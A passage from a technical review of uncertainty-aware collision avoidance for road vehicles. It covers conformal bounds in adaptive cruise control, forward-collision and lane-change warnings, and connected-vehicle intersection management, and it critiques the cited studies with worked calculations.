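Wide bounds also slow the vehicle down. When Yang and colleagues allowed 60 milliseconds of forecasting time per cycle, the robot needed an average of 170 steps to reach its goal with an accurate forecaster. With a smaller, less accurate forecaster, and therefore wider bounds, it needed 195 steps.

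### From the bound to the brakes

A control barrier function is a quantity, calculated from the current positions and speeds, that is zero or positive as long as the situation counts as safe. The controller may choose only actions that keep it from falling below zero. Lee and colleagues use

$$h=\kappa\,(g-g_0)+v_{\text{lead}}-v_{\text{ego}}$$

where $g$ is the gap, $g_0$ is 20 m and $\kappa$ is 2 per second. At equal speeds, $h$ is zero when the gap is exactly 20 m. If the ego vehicle is 4 m/s faster, the gap has to be at least 22 m.

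Every 0.01 seconds, the controller has to pick an acceleration that leaves the next $h$ no lower than a fraction $\alpha$ of the present one. A fraction near 1 would let the reserve shrink only gradually. The value in the study is 0.0001, so the car may use up almost the whole reserve in one step. The next $h$ also depends on what the lead vehicle does during the step, and here the conformal bound $q$ comes in. The controller assumes that the lead vehicle brakes at $q$ and solves for the ego vehicle's highest permitted acceleration:

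$$u_{\max}=-q-\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa\Delta t/2}\,(v_{\text{ego}}-v_{\text{lead}})+\frac{1-\alpha}{\Delta t\,(1+\kappa\Delta t/2)}\,h$$

With the study's settings, this limit is $-q-1.98\,(v_{\text{ego}}-v_{\text{lead}})+99\,h$. Suppose $q$ is 2.10 m/s² and both cars are travelling at the same speed. At a gap of 20 m, the limit is −2.10 m/s², so the ego vehicle has to brake. At 20.02 m, $h$ is 0.04 and the limit is +1.86 m/s². An ordinary cruise rule first computes an acceleration towards the set speed, and a filter then lowers it to the limit if it is higher.

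### Marginal and conditional coverage

The 90% in the example with 99 errors is an average over many possible calibration sets, which statisticians call marginal coverage. A carmaker, however, would calibrate once and use the same bound every day. If its recordings happened to contain few hard stops, the bound would be too low for as long as the cars used it. Conditional coverage is the coverage obtained with one particular calibration set, and a conditional guarantee gives the level of confidence that this coverage is high enough.

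Lee and colleagues wanted $h$ to stay at or above zero for ten steps in a row with a probability of at least 80%, and they wanted 85% confidence that the calibration set in use achieves this. Since $0.978^{10}$ is about 0.8, each step may have a miss rate of 2.2%. The conditional version lowers that rate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted 15% chance of a bad calibration set divided by the ten steps, or 1.5%. With 10,000 calibration samples the correction is 1.45 percentage points, which leaves a miss rate of 0.76%. The marginal bound is then the 9,781st smallest of the 10,000 values, and the conditional bound is the 9,926th.

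They ran 10,000 simulated trials, each with a new calibration set of 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps (ten seconds) of driving. At each step, the simulator drew the lead vehicle's acceleration independently from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, and capped braking at 8 m/s². The controller received only the samples. Both cars began at 20 m/s with a 20 m gap, and the ego vehicle's set speed was 30 m/s, so the filter had to intervene constantly. A trial passed if at least 80% of the ten-step windows that began safely also stayed safe.

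| Bound on the lead vehicle's braking | Average size (m/s²) | Trials that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.56 | 52.23% |
| Conditional | 2.10 | 99.97% |
| Worst case, from the simulator's own cap | 8 | not reported |

As expected, about half the marginal bound's trials pass, because its windows stay safe about 80% of the time on average, which is also the pass mark. The conditional bound passes so often because its correction is larger than needed. A miss rate of 0.76% per step gives a 93% chance of ten safe steps, well above the 80% required. Lee and colleagues name tighter calibration rules as future work.

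### What the trials counted as safe

Ten steps of 0.01 seconds last a tenth of a second. Even with a 93% chance of staying safe in each tenth, the chance of going a full second without a violation is only about 47%.

The violations are tiny, though. By the study's formula, one step of the hardest possible braking takes $h$ from zero to about −0.06, which at equal speeds is a gap 3 cm short of 20 m. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of crash risk. The conditional bound's advantage over the worst-case bound is also small. For the same positions and speeds, the conditional bound permits 5.90 m/s² more acceleration, but once each controller has settled behind a steady lead vehicle, the worst-case controller follows only about 3 cm further back.

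A longer horizon would need much more data. For a 99% chance of staying safe over five seconds, with the same 85% confidence, the conditional formula needs about ten billion samples to give a finite bound, or three years of non-stop driving at 100 samples a second. Most of that comes from the crude correction. An exact calculation, which uses the largest sample as the bound, needs about 400,000 samples.

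The weakest point is how the simulated lead vehicle drives. Its acceleration is drawn at random every hundredth of a second, so hard braking hardly ever lasts, and its speed typically drifts by only about 0.2 m/s over the ten seconds. The ego vehicle never reached its limit of 0.3 g, about 2.9 m/s², in any trial.

Suppose instead that the lead vehicle brakes from 20 m/s to a standstill at 7 m/s². Even if the ego vehicle immediately brakes at its limit of 0.3 g, it hits the lead vehicle 3.2 seconds later at almost 11 m/s (38 km/h). The function counts some situations as safe that the brakes cannot handle, so a better value of $q$ would not prevent this collision. For example, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, a gap of 25 m gives $h=0$, which counts as just safe, but the formula then requires braking at about 22 m/s². A real car could switch to an emergency braking system that brakes harder than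 0.3 g, but no car brakes at 22 m/s².

### Bounding the camera's error

Lee and colleagues assumed that the gap is known exactly and treated the lead vehicle's behaviour as uncertain. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024) presented an earlier design in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*. They treated the gap as uncertain, estimating it from two forward cameras, and assumed that the lead vehicle holds its speed.

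Three neural networks each estimate the gap and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the software combines the results into one estimate with one spread. The calibration score is the error divided by that spread, so the resulting bound widens when the networks' estimates differ. Li and colleagues trained the networks on 29,580 examples from the driving simulator CARLA and calibrated on 10,000 more. All the training images showed one model of car on one map at noon in clear weather.

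The controller subtracts one gap estimate from the next to get the relative speed, so errors in either estimate carry over, and the miss rate doubles. If the bound on each gap is 0.3 m and the estimates are one second apart, the bound on the relative speed is 0.6 m/s. The bound on the gap three seconds ahead is then 0.3 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.1 m. The widening band of possible gaps is called a tube. An MPC controller plans three seconds ahead, recalculates every 0.1 seconds and tries to keep the whole tube at least 10 m from the lead vehicle.

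Sometimes no plan can do that with a wide tube. The controller then narrows the tube and reports a lower probability of safety. If the narrowed bound still covers 9,500 of the 10,000 calibration errors, the reported probability is at least 90%. If it covers only half, the guaranteed probability falls to zero. If even a tube of zero width does not fit, the car brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s². This is a sensible fallback, but it weakens the conformal guarantee, which applies to a miss rate fixed in advance, because the controller picks a new rate after processing the current images.

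In tests that matched the training conditions, the bounds covered the true gap well at an 80% setting. They widened at distances beyond 20 m, where the lead vehicle shrank to about a pixel in the images, and also in rain, at night, and when the researchers altered pixels to mislead the networks. This widening is useful, but calibrating at clear noon does not guarantee any coverage rate at night. In the cruise test, the ego vehicle began too close, braked hard, regained a safe gap after two seconds and then slowed down with the lead vehicle. Li and colleagues do not report a violation rate over many runs.

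The constant-speed assumption is a serious weakness. A lead vehicle that brakes at 3 m/s² for three seconds covers 13.5 m less than the plan assumed, which is more than the 10 m the tube is meant to protect. Replanning ten times a second corrects much of this error, but the stated probability does not account for it.

### Forward-collision warning with learned forecasts

A forward-collision warning system alerts the driver and leaves the braking to them. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one that uses a neural network to forecast the positions of surrounding vehicles over the next 1.2 seconds from 0.8 seconds of their motion data. The network also estimates a lower and an upper limit for each position, and conformal calibration shifts both limits by the same amount until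 they reach the target coverage. At a 90% target, the limits covered 91.3% of positions with calibration and 87.5% without it.

The software then combines the forecast distance and time-to-collision, the width of the uncertainty interval, the relative speed and acceleration, and the road's curvature into one risk score. It issues a warning when the score exceeds the average of the last 50 scores by a set number of standard deviations, and 2.2 gave the best results. The 90% guarantee applies to the forecast positions, not to the warnings, because the interval's width is only one input to the score.

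On recorded data, 92.8% of the warnings were correct and the system caught 89.6% of the dangerous situations. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.912, compared with 0.768 for an improved time-to-collision rule. The false alarm rate was 8.2%, and warnings came 2.8 seconds ahead on average. The study also reports a miss rate of 6.8%, which is inconsistent with the 10.4% implied by catching 89.6%.

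The forecasts seem to matter less than the warning rule. Removing the part of the network that models interactions between vehicles raised the average displacement error from 0.73 to 0.92 m, and removing the part that models change over time raised it to 0.98 m. The F1 score stayed at 0.912 in both cases, but fell to 0.768 when a fixed threshold replaced the moving one. Warnings 2.8 seconds ahead must also use more than the forecast positions, which end at 1.2 seconds.

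The moving threshold can switch the warning off while the risk is still rising. If the risk rises in a straight line for 50 readings, the latest reading is only 1.7 standard deviations above their average, which is below the threshold of 2.2.

The false alarm rate is also a bigger problem than it appears. The reported figures imply that more than half of the test cases were dangerous. If one situation in 1,000 were dangerous on the road, the same rates would produce about 91 false alarms for every correct warning.

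### Braking that lasts and drivers who differ

All three designs rely on calibration data that resemble the road. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, measured how far human driving departs from independent, identically distributed draws. Eleven people drove behind an automated car that repeated the same speed programme, giving 109 recorded runs. Differences between drivers accounted for 75.3% of the variation that the fitted models left unexplained, and the unexplained part had a correlation of 0.569 with its own value five seconds later. These are errors in the gap that following drivers kept, but on a busy road most following drivers are also the lead vehicle for someone else. According to *When Context Is Not Enough* (2025), most car-following models leave out this correlation over time.

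A bound can have the right average coverage and still fail often for some drivers. Suppose it holds 95% of the time for nine drivers out of ten and only 45% of the time for the tenth. Its coverage over all ten is exactly 90%, but for a car following the tenth driver it fails 55% of the time. The conditional guarantee in the cruise control study does not rule this out, because it accounts for chance variation in the calibration set and still averages over lead vehicles.

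Correlation in time reduces the value of the data. Ten thousand samples taken every 0.01 seconds cover 100 seconds of driving, which might contain a single braking manoeuvre. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, worked out how much coverage this can cost. For a forecaster trained on separate data, which uses no earlier readings from the series, the loss is at most

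$$\frac{\tau}{n+1}+2\beta(\tau)$$

for any time gap $\tau$, where $\beta(\tau)$ now measures the dependence that remains between stretches of data that far apart. If the dependence faded completely after five seconds, or 500 samples, a calibration set of 10,000 could lose 5 percentage points. The cruise control design allows a miss rate of only 2.2% per step. With 500,000 samples, or 83 minutes of driving, the loss would be at most 0.1 points. Barber and Pananjady also prove that for some series the loss is about a quarter of this limit, so the limit is not merely a cautious estimate. It applies only if traffic keeps the same statistical character throughout.

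Even a bound that meets its coverage target could have all its misses during emergency stops. A 1% miss rate allows 36 seconds of misses per hour, enough for the bound to fail throughout twelve three-second stops.

### Recalibrating on the move

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly cover dependence or distribution shift, and they suggest methods for dependent data and adaptive calibration. Adaptive calibration corrects the working miss rate after every forecast:

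$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\eta\,(\delta-e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate, $\delta_t$ is the rate currently used to set the bound, $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment, and $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and $\eta=0.01$, one miss lowers $\delta_t$ from 10% to 9.1%, which widens the bound. Each success raises $\delta_t$ by 0.1 points, so nine successes cancel one miss. The long-run miss rate therefore settles at 10% however the traffic changes, though the average may still be 9 points from the target after 1,000 forecasts and 0.9 points from it after 10,000.

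*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with a control barrier function and MPC, and tests the result in simulation. Its coverage guarantee also holds only in the long run. With a similar controller in *Neural Barriers* (2026), coverage fell short at first and reached its target after about 1,000 samples, or ten seconds. That paper addressed the problem by training the first model on plenty of data beforehand. On the road, the controller has no record of errors for the driver of a car that has just cut in, and an emergency stop takes well under ten seconds.

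The method also receives the true outcome only after a delay, as *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) points out. For a forecast five seconds ahead, that delay is at least five seconds. Calm traffic makes the problem worse, because a long run of successes narrows the bound until it just covers 90% of ordinary errors. The bound is then at its tightest when the lead vehicle suddenly brakes.

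Methods designed for dependent data do better than their theory promises, but they still fall short of their target coverage when the dependence is strong. *pyconformal* (2026), a paper on a software package for conformal prediction, reports tests of two such methods on synthetic data with strongly correlated errors. They covered 85% and 89% of cases against a 90% target, so the worse one missed 15% of cases instead of the intended 10%. Dependence also makes a bound harder to check on the road. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) show in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* that dependence changes how much the measured coverage varies by chance, and that when it is very strong, this variation no longer follows a bell curve. A short test drive is then a poor check, and the usual error margins don't apply.

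*When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms among the causes of distribution shift, and explains that engineers cannot simply reuse the old calibration data when it occurs. Robust versions of conformal prediction widen the bound to allow for a certain amount of shift, but someone has to estimate that amount first.

A more direct fix would be to calibrate separately on hard-braking events. The car would have to recognise such an event as it began, which is easier if the lead vehicle broadcasts its braking state. Only hard stops would then count as calibration data, and engineers would need at least 4,999 of them for a total miss rate of 1% over 50 steps. At one hard stop per 28 hours of driving, as in the earlier example of the two forecasters, recording that many would take about 140,000 hours.

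## Warnings of side collisions during lane changes

Adaptive cruise control and forward-collision warning respond to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. During a lane change, the danger often comes from a car in the next lane, which may be less than two metres away. An ego vehicle changing lanes needs forecasts of the cars around the gap it is entering, while one staying in its lane needs early warning that another driver is about to cut in. Automated cars also make lane-change errors, and the robotaxi company Avride has issued a recall over such errors.

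### The time available

Two cars 1.9 m wide, each in the middle of adjacent lanes 3.5 m wide, are 3.5 − 1.9 = 1.6 m apart. If one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, they touch after 1.6 s. A driver who steers back with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² needs 0.5 s to stop the drift, and the car moves another 0.25 m in that time, so the driver has to start steering within 1.35 s.

| Sideways speed | Car's edge reaches the lane marking | Cars touch | Latest moment to start steering back |
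|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.6 s | 3.2 s | 3.08 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.6 s | 1.35 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 0.69 s |

*Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) cites median measured response times of 1.38 s in daylight and 1.63 s at night. At a drift of 1 m/s, a driver with the median daytime response therefore starts steering slightly too late, and one with the median night-time response starts after the cars have touched, so a warning has to come before the drift begins or very soon after.

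Most lane changes start more gently. In a cut-in simulated in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions* (Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang, 2022), the car accelerates sideways at 0.267 m/s² and closes a 1.75 m side gap in 3.6 s. But it has moved only 13 cm after one second and 53 cm after two, which is hard to tell from wandering within its lane. A forecaster that recognises the lane change after one second leaves 2.6 s to respond, and one that needs two seconds leaves 1.6 s. UN law has its own formula for the cut-ins that an automated car must be able to avoid.

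### Time-to-collision in two directions

Ordinary time-to-collision does not include sideways distance. Software that ignores a neighbouring car until its centre has crossed the lane marking will miss side contact. In the 3.5 m lanes, the cars touch once the neighbour has moved 1.6 m sideways, but its centre reaches the marking only after 1.75 m. Software that treats the neighbour as already in the ego vehicle's lane raises a false alarm whenever the ego vehicle overtakes.

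The two-dimensional version calculates one time for each direction. Let $d_x$ be the gap along the lane and $u_x$ the speed at which it closes, and let $d_y$ and $u_y$ be the same quantities across the lane. Then

$$T_x=\frac{d_x}{u_x}\qquad T_y=\frac{d_y}{u_y}\qquad \text{TTC}_{2D}=\min(T_x,\,T_y)$$

$T_x$ counts only if the cars will overlap sideways at that moment, and $T_y$ only if they will overlap lengthwise. A time that doesn't meet its condition is set to infinity. The table gives an example with two cars 4.5 m long in the same lanes as before, with the other car moving towards the ego vehicle's lane at 1 m/s.

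| Gap along the lane | Closing speed | TTC along the lane | Two-dimensional TTC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 m of overlap) | 1 m/s | Undefined | 1.6 s | Side contact |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.6 s | Side contact |
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | Ego vehicle hits the other car's rear |
| 5 m | 10 m/s | 0.5 s | Infinite | Ego vehicle gets past first |

In the second row, the ordinary TTC falls to zero and then no longer has a value once the ego vehicle draws level, 0.6 s before the cars touch. In the last row, it gives its most urgent warning even though the cars do not collide.

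This formula assumes that both vehicles point the same way, so it works poorly for a lorry with a semitrailer, whose two parts can point in different directions. Behera and colleagues first rotate the lorry's dimensions and speeds into the car's frame of reference and calculate when the tractor would touch the car. They then move both vehicles forward in small time steps up to that moment, work out the trailer's position from the angle at the joint, and check whether the trailer touches the car sooner. The method has two versions, one assuming constant speed and the other constant acceleration, and each takes around a hundred-thousandth of a second to run.

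Behera and colleagues tested both new measures, one assuming constant speed and the other constant acceleration, in the CARLA simulator. They simulated 30 cut-ins by a lorry in front of a car, with three trailer lengths; 15 ended in a sideswipe and 15 in a rear-end collision. The new measures correctly classified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, while the older two-dimensional formula classified 7. At 1.38 s before impact, the median daytime response time, the average error for sideswipes was 9.7% (about 0.13 s) with constant speed and 12.2% (0.17 s) with constant acceleration, against 32.3% (0.45 s) for the older formula. Behera and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%, meaning percentage points; relative to the older formula, the error fell by between 62% and 70%. For rear-end collisions, the older formula was slightly better.

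The estimates were less reliable earlier on. Two seconds before a sideswipe by the 13 m trailer, the middle half of the constant-speed estimates spanned three seconds. All 30 runs ended in a collision by design, so the test provides no evidence about false alarms.

### One forecast for all the cars around a lane change

Two-dimensional TTC still assumes that vehicles continue their present motion in a straight line. The system in *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a learned forecast to warn the driver who is changing lanes. Its input is the recent positions of all vehicles within five seconds' travel ahead of the ego vehicle and within 250 m behind it, about the range of a long-range radar.

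Vehicles constantly enter and leave this zone, but many neural networks need a fixed number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore represent the traffic as a graph in which each vehicle is a node and each link is weighted by how strongly two vehicles' movements are related. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much one vehicle's position reveals about the other's. The more common weight, the inverse of the distance, gives two cars driving side by side a strong link even if neither affects the other. The network uses their graph to forecast the paths of all the vehicles together.

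The software then draws each vehicle as a rectangle at its forecast positions and tests every pair for overlap. Two rectangles do not overlap if their projections are separate along any one of the four directions set by their sides. To give the rear driver some time to react, the software lengthens the rear vehicle's rectangle by the distance it covers in 0.6 s.

Suppose the forecast puts the ego vehicle's centre 9 m ahead of the follower's and 1.7 m to the side, with both cars parallel to the lane, 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide. Their widths overlap by 0.2 m, but their bumpers are 4.5 m apart, so the cars do not touch. At 10 m/s, however, the follower's rectangle is 6 m longer, so the two rectangles overlap in both directions and the system issues a warning.

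The warning gives the driver the location of the forecast collision, ahead or behind, and its time window. It also covers collisions that the lane change might cause between two other vehicles. In the recorded traffic, Zhang and colleagues counted the moments when a TTC in the zone was below five seconds. Vehicles next to the lane changer accounted for 56.2% of them, vehicles further ahead for 36.7% and vehicles further behind for 7.1%. Covering collisions between other vehicles makes the system more considerate, but it also gives the driver warnings about collisions that would not involve the ego vehicle.

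The data came from drone footage of a motorway section with an on-ramp, in the public INTERACTION collection. The footage covers 95 minutes and 10,359 vehicles, from which the researchers extracted 173 complete lane changes. They kept a fifth for testing and used 40% of the rest for validation, leaving only about 83 for training. The table gives the errors in metres, and also gives the sideways error (RMSE) for the same network with distance-based weights.

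| Horizon | Average displacement error | Final displacement error | Sideways error | Sideways error, distance-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 2 s | 1.26 | 2.28 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 3 s | 1.45 | 2.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 4 s | 1.84 | 3.43 | 0.91 | 1.28 |

Using mutual information lowered the network's average and final displacement errors at every horizon. However, it did not lower the sideways error at 1.5 or 2 seconds, so it brings no clear gain for side-collision warnings, which use a 2-second horizon.

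A sideways error of 0.58 m is also large compared with a gap of 1.6 m. For two cars that are level with each other and stay in their lanes, the error in the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.82 m if their forecast errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The forecast then wrongly shows the gap closing in about 2.6% of cases. With the four-second error of 0.91 m, that share rises to about 11%.

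Zhang and colleagues report neither a hit rate nor a false alarm rate for the warnings. They evaluated the system by its effect on simulated traffic, using a SUMO model of the same road with the system in 5% of vehicles. After a warning, a simulated driver was equally likely to change speed or to have a response time of 1.3 s instead of 1.7 s. The shorter response time came from earlier research, so part of the benefit was assumed in the simulation.

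The main safety measure was the braking a vehicle needs to avoid a crash. Other studies put the danger level at about 2.3 to 2.4 m/s². With the system, most lane changers needed only about 0.3 m/s² at worst, and none needed more than 3 m/s². Above 2.6 m/s², warnings based on ordinary time-to-collision (TTC) brought no clear improvement over having no warnings. Traffic flow rose by 2.7% compared with no warnings, to 421 vehicles in 15 minutes. Only about 21 cars per run (5% of 421) were warned, too few to estimate how often rare dangerous cases occur.

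### What V2V messages add

Zhang and colleagues took their 0.6 s allowance from an earlier warning system for connected cars, which Lyu, Wen and colleagues (2022) presented in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction and Cut-In Collision Warning Model*. The system first uses a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with the widest possible margin, to decide whether the neighbouring car's motion looks like the start of a lane change. The researchers chose the classifier's inputs by repeatedly discarding the least useful one. The system forecasts a lane change only if the classifier detects one, the move is feasible and the car's offset from the lane centre is changing fast enough. An LSTM network then forecasts the path, and a rectangle test like the one above checks for a collision.

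Requiring all three conditions reduces false alarms but makes the system miss some lane changes. If each condition were wrongly met in 20% of ordinary driving, independently of the others, all three would be met in only 0.8%. But if each were correctly met in 95% of real lane changes, the system would catch only 86% of them. In practice both effects are weaker because the conditions depend on one another. A car that moves sideways quickly is also more likely to be classified as changing lanes. Lyu and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator and with real cars. Its warnings were more accurate and better timed than those of a traditional warning model.

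They argue for V2V because a single car's sensors give too little information about the surrounding traffic, so warning systems misjudge risks and omit necessary warnings. A V2V message gives the neighbour's heading directly. At 25 m/s, a car drifting sideways at 1 m/s has a heading only 2.3 degrees from the lane's direction, which a camera has to infer from sideways positions that change by 10 cm every tenth of a second. However, the message does not include the driver's intention, so the system still needs the classifier, and the gap shrinks by another 10 cm for every tenth of a second of radio delay.

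Vehicles can also share what their sensors detect. Manzour, Elias and colleagues (2025), in *Design Insights and Comparative Evaluation of a Hardware-Based Cooperative Perception Architecture*, tested this on a 40 m track. A golf cart with a stereo camera followed a Peugeot, and a small robotic car without sensors of its own drove in the next lane. When the Peugeot braked suddenly, the golf cart's driver had to change lanes. Without a forecast, the small car kept going and left no safe gap, so the golf cart had to brake hard. In the test with a forecast, a relay processed the golf cart's data and sent it to the small car, which predicted the lane change and slowed down in time. The data included the reason for the lane change before the golf cart moved sideways. No vehicle averaged more than 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), and the researchers still had to handle communication delays, heavy computing loads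 and heat.

### Probability times severity

A yes-or-no overlap test gives the same result for a likely collision and a barely possible one, and for a light scrape and a violent crash. Wang and colleagues combine these factors in one risk score, which they calculate for every moment $\tau$ over the next three seconds:

$$R=\max_{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{3} m_i(\tau)\,c_i(\tau)\,s_i(\tau)$$

The sum covers the neighbour's three possible manoeuvres, which are keeping its lane, moving left and moving right. Here $m_i$ is the probability of manoeuvre $i$, $c_i$ is the probability of a collision if the neighbour makes it, and $s_i$ is the severity of that collision as an energy in joules. One LSTM network estimates the manoeuvre probabilities. A second forecasts the neighbour's position for each manoeuvre, with its uncertainty. The collision probability is the share of that uncertain area in which the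 two cars would overlap.

The severity is $\tfrac12 M\beta^2\Delta V^2$, where $M$ is the ego vehicle's mass, $\beta$ is the other car's share of the combined mass and $\Delta V$ is the difference in velocity. For two cars of 1,500 kg and a difference of 3 m/s, it is about 1,690 J. If the neighbouring car has a 60% chance of moving over, and a 20% chance of colliding if it does, the risk is 0.6 × 0.2 × 1,690, or about 200 J. Wang and colleagues set the alarm at 100 J, so a collision probability of about 6% triggers it at a difference of 3 m/s, and about 0.5% does at 10 m/s. This threshold therefore allows many more false alarms when a crash would be severe.

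The metric was tested on 400 simulated cut-ins, with both cars at speeds between 20 and 39 m/s. The ego vehicle crashed in 85 of them, always when it was 1 to 5 m/s faster than the other car. The metric classified all 400 runs correctly and gave an average of 3.43 s of warning before a crash. An older version, which used a fixed assumption about acceleration instead of a learned forecast, also classified every run correctly but gave 2.49 s. Ordinary TTC with a 3 s threshold gave 1.31 s and missed 48 crashes. The ego vehicle was 3, 4 or 5 m/s faster in exactly 48 runs, and by the geometry of the simulation, the cars in those runs touch before the other car's centre reaches the lane marking.

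The perfect score is less impressive because Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same 400 runs they used to compute it, and the neighbour made the same sideways movement in every run. In 210 of the 315 harmless runs, the ego vehicle was no faster than the car ahead and so could never have reached it. Those runs are easy to classify, which makes them a weak test for false alarms.

The intention network's results on real traffic are more informative. It was about 95% accurate on German motorway data with equal numbers of left, right and no lane changes, but in the raw data cars keep their lane in about 97.5% of cases. If the network recognised 95% of the lane changes and mistook 5% of the other cases for lane changes, only about a third of the lane changes it forecast would be real. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the raw proportions instead, it recognised lane keeping almost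 perfectly but missed more lane changes. They preferred the balanced training, despite its extra false forecasts, because cut-ins are the dangerous cases.

### Crashes that happen only in the forecast

In *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues measured false crashes directly. They filmed a busy merging section in Nanjing by drone during morning rush hours for a year and recorded 50 crashes. From the footage they extracted 1,374 lane changes by drivers who had to get around a crash. These lane changes began at an average of 1.33 m/s and lasted 18.5 s, compared with 10.9 s for ordinary voluntary lane changes. In 79.4% of them, the driver had to give up at least one gap because the car behind it would not yield.

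The researchers trained a network to forecast the path of the vehicle changing lanes from one second of data. As an intermediate step, the network forecast whether the car behind would yield. None of the lane changes in the test set ended in a crash, so a forecast path that ran into another vehicle's actual path counted as a false crash.

| Forecaster, 5 s horizon | Average displacement error | Final displacement error | False crash rate |
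|---|---|---|---|
| With yielding forecast | 0.71 m | 1.90 m | 1.9% |
| Same network without it | 0.84 m | 2.15 m | 5.1% |
| Older LSTM model | 0.80 m | 2.20 m | 3.1% |

The last two forecasters have nearly the same displacement errors, yet one produces 65% more false crashes than the other, partly because of how false crashes were counted. The two newer networks generate a different path each time they run, so the researchers ran each one 20 times per case and counted a false crash if any of the 20 paths hit something. The share of single paths that crash could therefore be as low as 0.26% for the network without the yielding forecast. The rule still suits a cautious planner, which would brake if any forecast path led to a collision. The yielding forecast reduced false crashes by removing implausible paths, such as a car at walking pace swerving into a gap that was about to close.

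A system that made two forecasts a second would make 37 during an average lane change of this kind. If each had an independent 1.9% chance of falsely predicting a crash, about half of all lane changes would produce at least one false prediction. Errors in successive forecasts tend to be similar, so the real share would be lower, but a driver in a long queue could still get several needless alarms.

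Two-dimensional TTC would do far worse in this traffic. It fell below 2 s, a common limit for a risky encounter, at some point in 41% of the lane changes after a crash, compared with 16% of those required by the road layout and 9% of voluntary ones. If the test set was typical, a warning at 2 s would have sounded in about four out of ten post-crash lane changes that ended safely.

### Early warnings against false ones

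Acting early helps when the forecast is right. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car that cuts in to avoid a slower vehicle. The forecaster recognised the lane change about 2.5 s before the car crossed the marking. An ego vehicle that responded only once the other car was in its lane began to brake 0.97 s before impact and crashed. With the forecast, it began to respond about 3.5 s before the crash would have occurred and avoided it, either by braking or by moving into a free lane. These results come from one representative run out of three for each strategy, so they illustrate the benefit but do not measure how often it occurs.

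The same runs suggest how disruptive a wrong forecast could be. Early braking peaked at 4.4 m/s², less than the 6.4 m/s² before the crash, but still hard braking in response to a car that might have stayed in its lane. Changing lanes needed braking of only 0.6 m/s², but it requires a free lane on the other side. It also reduced the TTC to 1.3 s, compared with 3.9 s for braking, even though the cars were passing safely side by side. An alarm based on ordinary TTC would therefore have treated the gentler manoeuvre as more dangerous.

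More accurate forecasts do not necessarily produce better warnings. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, point out that engineers usually design the rule that turns forecasts into warnings separately, and that it may stop working well after they retrain the forecaster. Their alternative learns a risk score $R$ from pairs of moments, with a probability that moment $a$ is more dangerous than moment $b$ of

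$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_a-R_b)}}$$

A score difference of 2 gives 88%. Some of the pairs come from records of real crashes and near-crashes, in which later moments generally rank as more dangerous than earlier ones. Others come from comparisons with uneventful driving and from physically altered versions of the same scenes. Nobody has to assign a numerical risk to each moment. On two large collections of everyday driving, the method gave earlier and more precise warnings than existing risk measures, including on data from outside its training set. It still depends on crash records, which are scarce even in studies covering millions of miles.

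How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does in response. When the ego vehicle is about to change lanes, a false alarm only makes the driver wait a few seconds for another gap, so a long horizon and a low threshold make sense, although Behera and colleagues warn that too much caution here also disrupts traffic. A false alarm is more dangerous when the ego vehicle stays in its lane and brakes for a neighbour that never moves over, because the driver behind may not stop in time. If only a third of forecast lane changes are real, the car should respond to a forecast alone by doing little more than easing off the accelerator to open the gap, and should brake harder only once the neighbour's sideways movement confirms the lane change.

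## Collision alarms for connected vehicles at city intersections

At a city crossroads, a building may hide a car on a collision course until a second or two before impact, leaving the ego vehicle's sensors no earlier data from which to forecast its path. Cars can share the missing data by radio, either directly or through a server that combines messages from every nearby vehicle. Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2023) designed such a server, the intersection manager, in *Edge-assisted ML-aided Uncertainty-aware Vehicle Collision Avoidance at Urban Intersections*. It runs at the edge of a 5G network, on a computer near the base station covering the crossroads, which avoids the delay of using a distant data centre. It forecasts every vehicle's path and sends a braking instruction to any two that seem likely to collide.

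### How the intersection manager works

Each vehicle reports its motion ten times a second. For every vehicle, the forecaster uses the last three seconds of these reports, the lane and road it is on, and the position and speed of the vehicle ahead. The lane is useful because drivers can turn only from certain lanes.

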